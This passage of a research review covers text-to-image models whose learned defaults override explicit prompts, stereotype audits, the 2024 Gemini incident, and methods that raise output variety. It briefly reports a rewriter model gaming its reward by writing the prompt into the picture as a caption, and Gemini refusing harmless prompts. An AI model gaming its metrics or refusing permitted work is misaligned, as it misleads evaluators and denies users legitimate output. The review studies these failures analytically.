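| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

MAI Image 2.5 is the clearest case of an override. It set every dial to ten past ten whether the prompt gave no time, gave it in digits or described the hands, yet it drew every requested time correctly when given a diagram. Ideogram 4.5 also drew none of the times given in digits, but it seldom drew ten past ten even when the prompt gave no time, so it more likely had trouble converting times into hand angles. Krea 2 failed with a diagram too, so it may be unable to draw the requested times.

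The drawing is not a perfect control, because it also made some dials flatter and plainer, which may have made them easier to draw or read. An earlier trial on the same 52 models also supports the override explanation. In six pictures, the requested time appeared as text on the dial, such as in the date window, while the hands stayed at ten past ten. Some part of those systems had processed the time correctly, but this did not affect the hands.

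### Glasses, hands, legs and reversed roles

The wine glass that stays half full when the prompt asks for a full one is about as famous as the clocks, but there is much less evidence for it. Cazzaniga mentions it as a parallel case but doesn't measure it. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) shows commercial models failing at prompts about the state of objects, and its prompts include a cup "filled to the brim with hot coffee".

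*UReason* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which a model drew brown liquid in a cup that the prompt described as "empty except for the ice". This may not be a default, because the task started from a cup of brown iced coffee and the model repeated this in its written reasoning, so the colour could have come from there. For wine, a good test would compare a full glass of wine with a full glass of water. A model that can't draw full glasses should fail at both, while a model with a default specific to wine should fail only at the wine.

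Left-handed writing is another popular example. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) examines handedness in prompts that don't specify it, so it measures the default rather than an override. Right-handed actions were more common in sports than in everyday tasks that need fine finger movements. A test for override would request left-handed and right-handed writers equally often. A model that ignores the requested handedness would draw people writing with their right hand in both cases, whereas one that confuses left and right would get some of each wrong.

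In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested ChatGPT twice on the same prompts for unusual bodies and objects. He allowed three attempts per prompt and described the mistake after each failure. ChatGPT failed at 11 of 17 prompts in November 2024, but at only four of those 11 in July 2025. It failed three times to draw a rabbit with four ears in 2024, then succeeded on the first attempt in 2025. When asked for a violin without a bridge, it included the bridge in all three attempts in 2024 but left it out in 2025.

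Some of the remaining failures look like overrides. When asked for an aeroplane with an eagle's wings, the model drew a plane with both eagle wings and ordinary ones, even after Davis had pointed out the mistake. It could evidently draw an eagle's wings, so inability doesn't explain why it kept the ordinary ones. Its first attempt at a bicycle without wheels kept the front wheel. But the same model also struggled to show both pedals of an ordinary bicycle, so its trouble with bicycles wasn't limited to unusual requests. Davis judged one picture per attempt, so the results show what the model could produce but not how often.

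Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. To test models that read images, they needed pictures that contradict expectations, such as a peacock with three legs. They asked Gemini to edit pictures of animals to give each animal an exact number of legs, from one to five. Two annotators who did not know the requested number then counted the legs. The researchers rejected 192 of the 302 candidates (64%).

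That isn't an override rate, because they also rejected pictures with unclear legs, visible editing marks or blur. They report no rejection rate for ordinary pictures to serve as a matched control. Such a control matters a great deal when a prompt specifies a number. In *FineGRAIN* by Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), human judges found that five open models, from Stable Diffusion XL to FLUX.1 [dev], never produced the right numbers of objects for a set of counting prompts. The prompts included ordinary scenes, such as two apples and three bananas on a plate. If a model like that draws a five-legged dog with four legs, it may be unable to count.

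The same study has a category of prompts that reverse a normal relation, as in the classic example of a horse riding an astronaut. FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 each succeeded in 6.7% of cases, and two of the other models in none. Ordinary spatial relations were easier, but FLUX.1 [dev] still succeeded in only 50% of cases and Stable Diffusion XL in 10%. For FLUX.1 [dev], the gap between 50% and 6.7% suggests an override. For Stable Diffusion XL, general weakness with relations explains most of the failure. However, the two sets of prompts describe different scenes, and each has at most 30 prompts, so 6.7% means two successes.

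Automatic judges can share the generators' bias toward typical images. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL 32B correctly identified the position of one object relative to another in 83% of ordinary pictures but only 41% of unusual ones. Such a judge could mark a correct picture of a three-legged peacock as a failure. Hayes and colleagues describe an opposite error, in which a judge shown the original prompt is more likely to rate the picture as a match. People who don't know the requested value are safer judges for override tests.

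### Prompts against a stereotype

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested that year's Stable Diffusion with prompts that contradicted stereotypes. For "a white poor person", most pictures still showed people with darker skin, some with blue eyes. "A photo of an African man and his mansion" produced a simple or broken-down house. When the prompt called the man wealthy, he wore a suit, but the house was still simple or broken-down.

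When prompted for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", OpenAI's DALL-E drew a woman who seemed to be listening to somebody else. With "blonde" in place of "disabled", it drew a woman leading the meeting, which shows that the model could depict a woman in that role.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion was fundamentally unable to separate poverty from Blackness, but their evidence is mostly selected examples, which can't establish such a general claim or show how often the failure occurs. Adding "from diverse cultures" to a prompt did widen the range of software developers and flight attendants shown, though not of people described as exotic or as terrorists. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 nearly always followed captions that stated a person's gender. A single stated attribute therefore usually overrode the default, and the failures occurred when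 the prompt combined two things that seldom appeared together in pictures.

Recent audits mostly examine what models do when the prompt doesn't specify identity. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with GPT Image 1.5 on prompts such as "a human being". Gemini drew men less than 15% of the time for every prompt. GPT Image mostly drew men, but for "someone" it drew mostly women. If both companies train on broadly similar pictures from the web, differences this large probably come from each company's choices of data and tuning.

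A general request to avoid stereotypes has mixed results. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* added such a request to prompts for objects meant for different groups of people. In Flux, the pictures for different groups became more alike but stayed varied overall. In GPT, the differences between groups also disappeared, but the pictures converged on one narrow style. The request had little effect in Qwen, where the groups stayed largely separate. These findings come from plots of image embeddings and cover only a few kinds of object.

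### Google's Gemini in 2024

Correcting a narrow default can also cause a generator to override instructions. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for German soldiers of 1943 and the US founding fathers, and received pictures that included people of colour. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly inappropriate.

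For "an engineer", such a correction adds variety that the prompt allows. The prompt for a soldier in the German army of 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity, but the year and the army largely determine it. A rule that applies to both prompts alike is itself a default, and here it overrode the context. The pictures would have scored highly on a measure of entropy because they were varied, but variety is only a good sign when the prompt leaves room for it.

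Google did not publish enough detail to show which part of the system was responsible. If a prompt rewriter had added words about diversity, the override would have happened in the prompt, and the image model would have followed the rewritten version exactly. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI's safeguards for DALL-E did too little. Bianchi and colleagues found that they gave a range of skin tones for occupations but left the stereotypes about African houses and disabled women in place.

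Raghavan also reported that Gemini had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. The stereotype benchmark *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found that Nano Banana 2 still returned no picture for 21% of the benchmark's prompts, and for 44% of those about race. GPT Image 2 did so for 0.3% of the prompts. A refusal isn't an override, because there is no picture to show a default, but refusals distort comparisons between models because each model is then judged on a different set of prompts.

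### What makes an override more likely

A strong default is more likely to override an explicit instruction, but its strength isn't enough on its own. The link between the words and the requested feature must also be weak. When the prompt gave no time, Seedream 5 Pro chose ten past ten almost as often as Flux.2 Max, yet it drew every requested time and Flux.2 Max drew none.

How weak an explicit instruction is depends on the kind of feature it asks for. Wang, Wu and colleagues had Gemini make five kinds of unusual picture, and the rejection rates differed widely from kind to kind.

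| Requested change | Candidates | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 64% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 62% |
| Object turned to face up or down | 158 | 49% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 11% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 10% |

A green flamingo contradicts experience about as much as a five-legged dog, so the strength of the expectation can't explain the difference. A fifth leg or an upside-down object requires a new arrangement of parts, which a colour change doesn't. Models can also produce unclear legs more easily than unclear colours, which probably adds to the gap. Hayes and colleagues found the same contrast in pictures generated from scratch. Four of their five models attached the right colour to the right object in at least 93% of cases, including combinations such as a red sheep in a white car.

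Leaving something out seems harder than adding it. In the same study, prompts that excluded an expected element, such as a park without trees, succeeded in 18% to 46% of cases. A plausible reason is reporting bias, since captions seldom mention what a picture lacks. In training, the word "trees" therefore nearly always appears with pictures of trees, so a prompt for a park with no trees may make them more likely.

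Reasoning in text before drawing can help. BAGEL-CoT, a version of the open model BAGEL that does this, scored 0.42 on CF-World's explicit prompts, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary version. Those prompts already describe the result, so part of the benefit may come from restating it more clearly. BAGEL-CoT still scored far below the 0.82 it reached on ordinary scenes.

Later processing can also strengthen an override, as preference tuning did with requests for angry faces and score distillation with requests for back views.

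## Ways to recover variety and what they show about the causes

Several methods make a trained generator's output more varied without retraining it, whereas correcting the reward requires further tuning. Because the network's weights stay fixed, these methods also help test why the output was typical. If a model that draws round cookies starts to draw square ones when only the noise or the prompt changes, it had already learned to draw them, so the default came from selection rather than a lack of ability. Seed selection for rare objects and changes to the guidance rule gave some evidence of this kind. How much other methods reveal depends on what they change.

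### The Vendi score for two pictures

Most of these studies measure variety with the Vendi score, the effective number of different pictures in a set. In *The Vendi Score* (2022), Friedman and Dieng adapted it from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a habitat.

The calculation starts with a table of similarities. Suppose two pictures have similarity *s*, where 1 means identical and 0 means entirely different. Dividing the table by the number of pictures gives a matrix with ½ on the diagonal and *s*/2 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, which describe how the variation splits between independent directions, are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. They add up to 1, so they have an entropy, like probabilities. The score is

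*V* = exp(−Σ λ ln λ),

where λ runs over the eigenvalues. Identical pictures have eigenvalues 1 and 0 and score 1. Entirely different ones have ½ and ½ and score 2. At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38. For a larger set, the maximum is the number of pictures, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes.

The similarities usually come from an image-recognition network. For T-DIG, their system for varying a chosen aspect of a picture, Khanuja and colleagues used TPIPS, a network that compares pictures only in an aspect described in words, such as "lighting". They also rescaled the score to (*V* − 1)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of pictures, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

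### Choosing from many ordinary draws

Group selection picks a small group of pictures from many candidates without changing the model, the prompt or the noise distribution. In *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) start with up to 128 candidates and usually keep four. Their program scores a group by adding how well each picture matches the prompt to how much each pair of pictures differs, and searches for the group with the highest score.

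Finishing every candidate would be slow, so the program discards some at each step, based on the network's current prediction of the finished picture. Starting with 64 candidates and halving them at each step until four remain takes 184 network runs over 20 steps, compared with 1,280 for finishing all 64. Generating four pictures the ordinary way takes 80. Early pruning works because the early predictions already show the layout. In the multi-step models, the predictions' scores after five steps had a correlation above 0.7 with the final scores.

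Since the candidates are ordinary draws, the model can already produce everything in the chosen group from that prompt. If 98% of a model's cookies are round, four draws have an 8% chance of including another shape, and 128 draws have a 92% chance. If only one cookie in a thousand has another shape, 128 draws have a 12% chance of including one. Group selection can therefore recover uncommon outputs, but it usually misses those the model almost never produces.

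### Adjusting the starting noise

Harrington and colleagues search for better noise instead of waiting for a lucky draw. Their program generates a set of pictures, measures how different they are, and calculates how small changes to each starting noise would increase the difference. It then adjusts the noise and repeats. The prompt and the network stay the same. For sets of four pictures, the Vendi scores were:

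| Model | Ordinary draws | Group selection | Adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 2.00 | 2.77 | 4.00 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.75 |

Four pictures of the same object can score a perfect 4.00 and still have features in common. The program optimised a closely related score from the same image-recognition network, so it probably reached the limit of what that network could distinguish. But a separate similarity measure, not used in the optimisation, also showed a large gain for SDXL-Turbo, from 0.262 to 0.457.

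Both are fast, distilled models, so they could still produce the alternatives after distillation, as in the tests by Tang and colleagues. The adjusted noise has a normal overall mean and spread, but its broad patterns of light and dark have changed to ones that a random draw would seldom contain. As with seed selection, the experiment therefore doesn't show how often the bare prompt would lead to these pictures. Starting with noise that has stronger broad patterns, without any optimisation, raised the scores only to 2.14 and 2.21.

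Lee and colleagues tested whether such methods recover the right distribution. Their artificial data had 80% of its points in an inner ring of eight clusters and 20% in an outer ring of eight. Guided sampling produced only the inner ring. An earlier method, which pushes pairs of samples apart, reached the outer ring but kept only four of the inner clusters. Their method, DetNO, reached all 16 clusters.

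DetNO maximises the volume that the model's first predictions span. For two pictures with similarity *s*, the squared volume is 1 − *s*². For a larger set, it is close to zero if any picture is nearly a combination of the others, even when every pair looks different enough. In a separate test, classifiers with few real training examples were more accurate when trained with DetNO's pictures than with ordinary draws. This is good evidence that the extra variety contained useful information and not just visual faults.

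### Disturbing the prompt or the network's features

Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, add noise to the prompt's embedding rather than to the picture. If *y* is the embedding and *n* is random noise, the network receives

*ŷ* = √γ *y* + *s*√(1 − γ) *n*,

where *s* sets the noise strength. At the start of the run γ is 0, so the network receives no information from the prompt. It then rises to 1, which restores the prompt for the final steps. Sadat and colleagues suspect that the prompt, especially under strong guidance, makes the conditional distribution so peaked that most seeds lead to the same few modes.

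With Stable Diffusion at a guidance strength of 9, CADS raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety, from 4.80 to 6.41. The output covered more of the variety found in real pictures (0.37, up from 0.25), but a slightly smaller share of it was realistic (0.63, down from 0.67). Weakening guidance in the early steps instead helped less.

These results support the idea that committing to the prompt early narrows the range of layouts. They are weaker evidence that the missing layouts belonged to the prompt's own distribution. While the network has no access to the prompt, it follows patterns from its whole training set, so a cookie could end up in a composition learned from pictures of something else.

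*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (June 2026) changes the network's internal features instead. In FLUX.1 [dev], the method generates several pictures together. During the first fifth of the noise schedule, it pushes the pictures' features apart in 30 small steps after the second of the network's 57 blocks. It then passes them through the same block again, which moves them back towards values the network normally uses, and continues with a blend of the two versions.

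Pushing features apart inside the network raised the Vendi score for sets of eight pictures from 2.77 to 3.57 and the time per picture from 1.59 to 1.70 seconds. Group selection from 128 candidates reached 3.61 but took 4.55 seconds. The match with the prompt fell slightly, from 32.43 to 32.05. Adding random noise to the features also increased variety, whereas adding noise to the developing picture damaged it. This suggests that the pictures had become alike inside the network, although pushing features apart may produce pictures that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

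### Writing several prompts from one

In T-DIG, the user enters a prompt, looks at some ordinary outputs and writes what should vary, such as "dog breeds". A language model then writes several versions of the prompt, and an unchanged image model generates an image from each. All the images in a set start from the same noise, so their differences come from the wording.

Khanuja and colleagues trained the language model by trial and error on about 76,000 combinations of prompt and requested variation. They rewarded it for variety in the requested aspect and penalized it for undesirable changes. They tested the system on 405 requests from 58 people, with four pictures per set. The table converts their rescaled scores back into effective numbers of different pictures.

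| Model | Ordinary draws | CADS | T-DIG | Change in prompt match, CADS | Change in prompt match, T-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | −9.1% | −3.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −7.5% | −0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | −5.2% | +1.6% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −3.4% | −5.1% |

On the rescaled measure, T-DIG averaged 2.3 times the variety of ordinary draws and lost less than 2% of the match with the prompt. CADS averaged 1.8 times the variety and lost 6% of the match. Group selection lost under 1% but reached only 1.3 times the variety, and sampling took up to 22 times as much computation. The gains are smaller than these multiples suggest, since T-DIG's 2.3 corresponds to an increase from about 1.5 to 2.1 different pictures out of four.

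The models whose outputs varied least by default gained the most variety, and all four ended at about the same level. Their default variety is therefore weak evidence of what they can draw. Khanuja and colleagues attribute the shared upper limit to the measure rather than the models.

Much of the benefit comes from telling a language model what to vary. Without the special training, the same language model averaged about 1.7 times the variety of ordinary draws. Training still helped with GPT Image 2, whose weights are not public. On 50 prompts, a rewriter trained with Qwen-Image raised the rescaled score by 0.27, compared with 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 given the same instruction. GPT Image 2 can therefore produce alternatives that it rarely produces unless the prompt describes them.

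Human raters gave T-DIG's sets an average of 7.4 to 8.3 out of 10 for variety in the requested aspect, depending on the model. Ordinary draws received 2.4 to 3.9 and CADS 3.9 to 5.1. Raters judged T-DIG's set both more varied and at least as faithful to the prompt in 57% to 83% of comparisons with ordinary draws. The range was 43% to 76% against group selection and only 48% to 58% against the untrained rewriter. Each percentage comes from a few dozen comparisons at most.

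### Variety of the wrong kind

A more varied set of outputs may not vary in the way the user wants. CADS nearly matched T-DIG on general visual difference but was clearly behind on variation in the requested aspect. T-DIG avoids this problem only for users who know what they want to vary and are willing to type it.

Higher scores can also come from worse pictures. Khanuja and colleagues showed this by adding the parts of their reward one at a time, using FLUX.2 [klein]:

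| Reward during training | Variety | Prompt match | Words per prompt | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.333 | 0.865 | 18 | 12.34 |
| Variety only | 0.617 | 0.228 | 90 | 1.44 |
| With penalty for poor prompt match | 0.458 | 0.857 | 123 | 11.64 |
| With penalty for length as well | 0.475 | 0.845 | 34 | 11.38 |
| With penalty for low HPSv3 as well | 0.454 | 0.849 | 29 | 12.35 |

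Rewarding variety alone gave the highest variety score, but the pictures mostly ignored the prompt. Even with penalties for a poor match and for length, the language model learned to raise the automatic match score by requesting the original prompt as a caption inside the picture. A final penalty discouraged this, but it relies on HPSv3, the reward model that scores happy faces above angry ones even when the prompt specifies anger. It may therefore discourage some unconventional pictures that users would want.

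Rewriting also brings in the language model's own defaults. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) found larger demographic skews in image systems built around language models than in systems without them, with the largest in Qwen-Image. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the language model's effect. The paper also decoded demographic attributes from the text-side representation of neutral prompts about occupations, and these matched the picture's attributes in 64% of cases. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because if text and pictures each independently showed men 75% of the time, they would agree on gender 62.5% of the time.

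T-DIG's users saw a milder version of the problem. One asked for women of different ethnicities and noticed that two of the four were Asian. Another asked for different styles of yukata, a light kimono, and got nearly the same garment in different colours.

### Asking instead of guessing

A generator that returns one picture could ask the user about the missing detail. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected benefit of the best picture after the answer, minus that of the best guess without it. In the 80/20 cookie example, asking raises the success rate from 80% to 100%, so the question is worth 20 percentage points. If 98% of users want a round cookie, the question is worth only 2 points and may not justify the interruption.

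To train an assistant to ask useful questions, M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed 1 to 15 details from each. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The untrained assistant recovered 14.8% of the missing details without asking questions and 27.7% with one question per missing detail. The trained assistant recovered 13.6% without questions and 78.2% with them, so the gain came from better questions. Without asking, even a capable language model could infer only about one missing detail in seven, which limits how well any default can match the specific picture a user has in mind.

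In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to reproduce photographs by writing a prompt and then answering an assistant's questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, though the trained assistant's questions and the answers to them were longer. Answering questions raised the generated picture's similarity to the photograph by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Both gains were small, perhaps because the participants' first prompts were already detailed, with a median length of 74 words.

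Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built assistants that list what a picture might contain, with a probability and an importance for each item. One chooses its next question by multiplying importance by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and offers ready-made answers. A simpler assistant that asked more open-ended questions without using the list got the best results. On a set of 30 artistic scenes, after 15 questions to a simulated user, its output scored 0.955 for matching the full description, compared with 0.353 for a picture drawn from the short prompt.

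Human raters ranked four pictures by closeness to the target, three from such assistants and one from the short prompt. An assistant's picture usually came first in about 80% of cases or more, but random choice would already give 75% because three of the four pictures came from assistants.

Both experiments assume that the user has a definite picture in mind. People who are still exploring may not know what they want until they see some options, so a set of varied pictures suits them better than a question. A T-DIG user who had asked for a gold mechanical butterfly in different materials preferred the stained-glass version, calling it "an option I wouldn't have thought of".

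### Causes that remain

None of these remedies corrects the training pictures or their captions, so a user who types "a cookie" without them gets the same distribution of outputs as before. They also don't give a model knowledge it lacks. A T-DIG user who wanted a clock numbered from 1 to 24 received only clocks with 12 numbers, and another couldn't reliably get four female dancers and one male dancer. If the link between the words and the picture is weak, rewording the prompt or making it more precise doesn't strengthen it.

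Stronger variation can even make a generator override more of the prompt. One user asked for an alien on a cloud, unnoticed by the people below. When the set became more varied, the outputs no longer met either condition.

T-DIG's most frequent failure was in varying the camera angle. In one user's set, the cookies and kitchens varied, but every picture had the same viewpoint. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that prompts alone can't fix this. The repeated viewpoint may also come from the starting noise, which is the same for every picture in a set and strongly affects the layout. Giving each rewritten prompt its own noise would test this.

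A remedy that works also doesn't show which stage of development made the default so common. Skewed captions, guidance, preference tuning or distillation could each have done so. To separate these causes, researchers would have to count how often the default appears in ordinary samples from the same model before and after each stage, as Tang and colleagues did for distillation.
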